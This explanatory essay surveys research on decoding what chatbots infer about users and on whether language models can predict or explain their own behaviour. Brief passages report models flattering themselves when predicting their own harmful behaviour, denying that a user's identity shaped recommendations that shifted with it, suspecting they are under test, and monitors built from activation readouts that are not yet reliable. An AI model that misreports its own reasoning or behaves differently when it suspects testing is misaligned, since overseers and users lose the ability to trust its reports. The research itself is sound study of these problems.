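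The resulting texts can contain traits of the user that the conversation implies, such as gender or occupation. They also revealed an assumption that the designers of a dashboard would probably not have thought to include. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have inferred from very slight cues that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

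People can also edit the text. The researchers rebuild the activity from both the original and the edited text, then use the difference to steer the model. When they changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" in a text about a planned rhyme, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. Applied to a user, this would resemble a text profile in which someone could correct the sentence "the user is a Russian speaker". But the published experiments edited claims about rhymes and rewards, so it is unknown how well this would work for claims about people.

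The main weakness is that the texts contain many false statements, and further training did not reduce their number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the method named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several points in the conversation. Jane could spot a false claim about what she had written by rereading her messages, but she would have nothing to check against if the text stated that the model thinks she is recently divorced.

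The texts also leave things out. In one safety test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the texts for the neighbouring words did not mention this. A readout that does not mention Jane's health is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred nothing about it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method generates hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for each sample of activity it reads. At 300 tokens per sample, reading the activity at every token of a 1,000-token conversation would mean generating 300,000 tokens. A service could practically read a few points in a chat, but not every point.

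In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement concerns catching misbehaviour by the model. A page shown to users arguably needs to be more reliable, because a monitoring team can investigate a doubtful alarm, while most users have no way to check what they read.

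### Asking the model instead

Jane could ask the chatbot what it thinks of her. This takes little effort, and with a closed model it is the only method she can use, because probes and decoders need access to the model's internal activity.

Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with asking the model directly, either through an open question, such as "What gender do you think I am?", or through a multiple-choice version. Asking often worked well with the small Llama model, especially in the multiple-choice form. It worked less well for gender, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious about the subject. On the PRISM conversations, the small model's answers matched the participant's stated gender 56% of the time, compared with 61% for the decoder.

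With the larger model, the decoder scored 47%, the open question 26% and the multiple-choice question 6%. A score of 6% is far below chance, which suggests that the model avoids giving an answer rather than that it lacks the information. The decoder's score is also poor, since always guessing "male" would score 50% in a group split evenly between men and women. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking the model may become less reliable as models grow more capable. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and a difference in how readily they decline to answer could also explain the result.

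A follow-up question may not reveal what a model had inferred about its user when it answered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for this when discussing models that suspect they are being tested, and both apply equally to inferences about users. The question lets the model reread the conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn when it wrote its answer. If Jane asks how old it thinks she is, the chatbot may work out an age that had no part in its earlier advice. The reply also depends on the model reporting honestly.

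Decoders share some of these faults. The Anthropic researchers trained their own question-answering decoder, and rewording a question shifted its scores by as much as ten percentage points. A question can also suggest its own answer. If asked whether the model has inferred that the user speaks Russian, the decoder can say yes without finding anything in the activity. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to limit such guessing by passing the activity through a small set of learned concepts before the decoder answers, so that each answer has to rest on concepts a researcher can inspect.

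### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model's internal activity reflects much of what is in the text, so a probe may find a property that plays no part in the model's answer. Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, illustrated the problem in a lecture with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!". The probe classes the writer as wealthy, but it might be responding only to the word "Rolls-Royce". One test would be to try "I wash other people's Rolls-Royces for a living" and see whether the probe still classes the writer as wealthy, which would mean it was responding to the words.

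Even a probe that passes this check might read something the model never uses. Steering directly tests whether the model uses it, and in the dashboard experiments steering did change the answers. But a strong push in any direction can disturb a model, so the experiment also needs to compare against a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison when they edited a text to turn a reward into a penalty, and their edit changed the model's choices more than a random push did.

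Choi and colleagues traced which individual units in the network most influenced the model's assumption about a user's country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened the units for France, the model increasingly treated users from elsewhere as French. The decoder's reading shifted too, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. This is good evidence that the decoder reads something the model acts on. They also found that a decoder reading a single middle layer could be about as accurate as one reading every layer but much worse at steering the model, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to influence.

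These tests show that changing a belief can change the answer, but not how much of the difference between the answers two real users get is due to that belief, because a strong push may move the activity further than any ordinary conversation would. Removing the belief would test this better. In the two-number example, subtracting 0.4w from Jane's activity gives (0.7, 0.9), which makes the total zero and the probe's reading 0.5, favoring neither option.

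Suppose a man and a woman with the same job and experience ask a model what salary to request, and it suggests $5,000 more to the man. If the gap shrinks to $1,000 when researchers neutralise the gender direction for both, about four-fifths of the gap depended on that direction. If it stays at $5,000, the model is either reacting to the wording or representing the user's gender in a form the probe misses. The same test could help explain why dialect changed OLMo 2's advice in the audit by Tonneau and colleagues.

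### Whose categories, and who sees them

A probe can find only what its makers have labelled. Chen and colleagues dropped the category "non-binary" because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The separate probes for "male" and "female" can both give low readings, but the dashboard has no label for such a user. Participants asked for more gender options and an ethnicity category. Any fixed list will also miss assumptions like the one about Russian speakers. A text readout can suggest a category, and a probe or a steering test can then check it across many conversations with less compute.

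Displaying the inferences also has drawbacks. Five of the 19 participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and six said it could be uncomfortable particularly when the inference was wrong. One woman "got a little offended" at not being understood. Another participant thought it would be unpleasant to have to mark oneself as of low socioeconomic status, so correcting the chatbot's model of the user can itself be a burden. But the woman who was offended also said that if such a model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

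The percentages may also mislead, because they come from probes trained on conversations full of hints. A reading of 95% may not be right 95% of the time in real use. A service could check this by comparing the readings with what consenting users report about themselves, then adjust the percentages. It could also reduce the discomfort by showing an inference only when steering it changes the answer. Jane would then see a guess about her income when she asks about flights to Hawaii, where the guess might work against her, but not when she asks for the boiling point of water.

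## Tests of whether a language model can say what it would do

Suppose Jane's chatbot recommends a cheap restaurant, and she wonders whether it would have chosen somewhere else had she never mentioned that she was saving for a house. The service could test this directly by removing that fact and running the chatbot again. Jane could also ask the chatbot what it would have recommended, which is quicker, but its self-report may be wrong.

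### When running the system is enough

Running the model settles a what-if question when someone can repeat the original input with only one thing changed. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had suggested a range, and the model had relied on them instead of working through the arithmetic.

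A chatbot chooses its words partly by chance, which can spoil such a test. Suppose it recommends an Italian restaurant in 60% of runs, whether or not it knows about the house. If Jane compares one run where it knows with one where it doesn't, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that only one of them will recommend an Italian restaurant. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In their test questions, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points.

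Hidden context is a problem mainly for users. Jane can open a new chat and leave out the house, but the chatbot may still receive her saved memories, material from old chats and the company's instructions. Only the company can see all of this and hold it constant. The company may also have updated the model since Jane got her answer, so a rerun would test the new version. To explain an old answer by running it again, the company has to keep the old model and the exact text that model received.

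Actions are harder to repeat than answers. If an assistant has already emailed Jane's landlord, nobody can unsend the email to see what would have happened otherwise. The service could rehearse the task with a simulated mailbox, but it would have to invent the landlord's replies, and the model might behave differently if it detected the simulation.

Finally, there may be too many changes to try, since remembered facts, like the entries in a large user model, can matter in combination. An accurate prediction could help pick out the few changes worth running.

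### Explanations that let a reader predict

An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets a reader predict what the system would do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for explanations that language models write in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation describes the model correctly, even though it is false about birds.

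To measure precision, researchers take an explanation, write related questions and ask a reader what answer the explanation implies for each. They then put the questions to the model. Suppose a chatbot recommends a café to Jane because she dislikes noise, and a researcher writes ten variants of the request. For eight of them the reader can infer an answer, for example that the chatbot would reject the café if it had live music. The other two change only the opening hours, and the remark about noise implies nothing about those. The chatbot's answers match the reader's inferences in six of the eight cases:

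precision = 6/8 = 0.75

The calculation excludes the two variants about opening hours. An explanation can therefore score highly by implying very little, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is higher when the explanation applies to a more varied set of questions.

"Do Models Explain Themselves?" tested whether people could use explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers to related questions. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, predictions based on the explanations were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. The explanation was a sensible statement about Morocco, but it would lead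 a reader to predict the wrong answer to the second question.

Explanations that people rated as more factually correct and coherent were no more predictive than others, and the correlation between these ratings and precision was only about 0.01. Disagreement among the raters can't account for this, because their ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with one another. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative about the model.

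Precision has a weakness of its own, because a reader might have predicted the answers without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models make predictions twice, before and after they see the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the same comparison into a score:

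gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If Jane's reader would have got five of the eight cases right without the explanation, the explanation raises accuracy from 0.625 to 0.75. The gain is 0.125/0.375, or one third, so the explanation removed a third of the reader's errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, help predict their other answers. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, then explained its answer. Five other language models tried to predict its answers to real cases that differed from the original in one or two features. Explanations from every model improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. Randomness in the models' answers was not the main limit on these gains. For Gemma 3 27B, the gain was 35%, while a predictor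 that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 91%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the related case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain was 6% for explanations of choices in such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for explanations of diabetes predictions.

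### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A model's explanation of itself may help a reader only because any competent observer would have given the same one. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models know something about themselves that outsiders do not, by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. The predictions were about small features of short answers, such as whether the number it gave would be even or which letter would come second in its reply. The model had to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning.

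Binder and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of correct answers to questions about its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o's behaviour was also predicted better by GPT-4o itself (49.4%) than by Llama (36.6%). Training on more examples did not close the gap. They suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the requested feature of that answer.

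If that is how it works, it should fail when the answer is long, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first word. The trained models did no better than a simple guess when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their own response. They also had no advantage over another model at predicting whether they would give in when a user challenged their answer. Llama got 74.5% of these cases right, and GPT-4o, predicting for Llama, got 76.5%. The training also didn't consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone could run the model and see what it does.

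The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is also open to the objection that a model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models better the more alike they were. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison, testing whether 21 open models' statements about grammar and likely next words reflected their actual probabilities better than a nearly identical model's statements did. The experiment found no evidence of special access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) likewise argues that a model introspects only if it outperforms another model that has the same outside information.

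### Thresholds and preferences

A person refused a loan wants to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of answer in 2025. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify that change for their own decisions. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. There were only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers ran them all and found exactly where the model's answer changed.

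They then asked seven models to alter a case so that their own answer would change. On the income task, the alterations changed the answer 97% of the time on average, but were usually much larger than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which reveals little about how large a house needs to be to change the answer. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models often made edits that were too small, and the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

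Unstable answers do not explain the failure, because for one model, 91% of the unsuccessful edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Errors in arithmetic do not explain it either, because o3 made no mistakes when calculating which of several cases was closest to the original. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, never considered what it would itself answer. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

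*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that larger models more often make edits that change their own answers. One style of prompt produced edits that were smaller and closer to human reasoning but changed the model's decision less often, so, as with explanations, the edits that looked better were not better predictions of what the model would do.

Models have done better at reporting how they weigh the features of a choice. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random positive or negative weight and showed the models the resulting choices but never the weights. When the models were later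 asked how much each feature mattered, the weights they reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with those that best explained their choices. Guesses by the same models before this training had almost no correlation with those weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75. It rose by a similar amount for preferences the models already had, from between 0.40 and 0.46 to about 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, because learning a preference might also teach a model to describe it.

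Even fairly accurate reported weights can give wrong answers to what-if questions. Suppose a chatbot reports weighting natural light at 60 and quiet at 30. Flat A scores 0.8 for light and 0.2 for quiet, for a weighted total of 54. Flat B scores 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 57, so a user would expect the chatbot to choose B. If the true weight for quiet is 10, the totals are 50 for A and 39 for B, and the chatbot will choose A. The report correctly ranked light above quiet, but it overstated the weight of quiet enough to change the predicted choice.

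### Newer models and new training

The least favourable recent evidence is in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The paper asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure from a user. It then used a correlation to check whether the predictions were higher for situations in which the behaviour was more common, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 none.

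| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
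| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about "you" was therefore no more informative than asking about AI agents in general, and it produced more flattering predictions. On six tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. In long tasks that involved using tools, the models saw only the opening situation, so they may have failed partly because such tasks are hard to forecast.

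One of the nine tests, which bears on what a system does for other people, measured how models' decisions varied with the demographic group of the person concerned. The models' predictions from a description had a correlation of −0.11 with the real pattern, and showing them the exact questions raised it to 0.26. The generic question did equally well. On this evidence, a user who asks a chatbot whether it treats other groups differently will learn little about that chatbot.

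Training on the results of real experiments is more promising. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models' predictions also improved for behaviours, prompt sources and planted hints that were absent from the training. But a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the researchers found no sign that the first model was using private knowledge of itself.

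In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that a model given such training can still describe its behaviour accurately as that behaviour changes. They taught a small model, Qwen3-8B, to state how its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question. The descriptions it learned from were based on an earlier version of the model, and training altered its behaviour slightly. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time. This happened only when the researchers also kept its behaviour close to the original during training. Each model learned about only one type of cue, so the result is hard to extend to ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

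### Why the results conflict

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on models' access to their own inner states mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers asked, whether they had trained the model for the task, and what they compared it with.

| Experiment | What the model had to supply | Trained for the task? | Comparison | Result |
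|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of a short answer | Yes | Another model trained on the same facts | Clear advantage |
| Song | Judgements about language | No | A nearly identical model | No advantage |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2025 | The smallest change that reverses a decision | No | The true threshold | Rarely found |
| Plunkett and colleagues | The weights behind its choices | Before and after | The original model's guesses | Clear advantage |
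| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | An explanation of one decision | No | Explanations by other models | Small advantage |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in some way | Mostly not | The same question about AI in general | No advantage |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of an edit | Yes | Another model trained on the same data | No advantage |
| Guo and colleagues | The effect of removing a cue | Yes | The model's own earlier behaviour | Follows current behaviour |

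How well a model predicts its own behaviour depends partly on the task, because a model can compute a one-word answer in a single step, but a tendency appears only over many conversations. It also depends on training. Mayne and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, and Binder's models did this poorly until they were trained to do it.

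Two accurate experiments can seem to disagree because they use different comparisons. In the 2026 research by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations had gains only 2 to 4 percentage points above those from models of other families, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. The objection about similarity applies here too, because a nearly identical model might have closed even that gap. Likewise, Guo and colleagues found that a model can follow its own changing behaviour, but an observer with fresh data might be able to learn everything the model knows about it.

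Jane needs a correct answer, which her chatbot could give from general knowledge of how chatbots behave, without any private knowledge of itself. If it has no advantage over other models, though, she might do better to ask one of them about it, which would at least avoid the flattery.

### From what-if to why

A true reason should support correct what-if predictions. If the chatbot chose a cheap restaurant because Jane is saving for a house, it should recommend cheap restaurants less often when that fact is removed. If it recommends them just as often over many runs, the reason is doubtful. Users and services can use this test to check an answer to a why question without understanding the network.

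The check can miss an influence or misidentify one. The house and a remark about disliking formal restaurants, for example, may each have been enough to produce the chatbot's recommendations. Removing either one would then change nothing, and only removing both would reveal their influence. Deleting the house might also delete the only hint about Jane's age, so the recommendations could change for a reason nobody mentioned. A reader can also draw the wrong inference from an accurate explanation, as one tester of Tutor3 did.

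Reading a model's internal activity has not yet made these predictions easier. Karvonen and colleagues gave a capable model three tools for reading another model's activity, including Anthropic's method for turning activity into sentences. None helped it predict which edits would change the other model's behaviour. The sentences usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the system.

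A service could therefore use the chatbot's stated reason to choose what to test. At 30 runs for each version of the request, testing only the fact the chatbot named takes 60 runs, far fewer than removing every remembered fact in turn. But a chatbot can name one true reason and omit another, and the shorter test would miss the second. The service should also vary some facts that the explanation leaves out, especially race, gender and income, because chatbots have denied that a user's identity influenced them when their recommendations had shifted with it.
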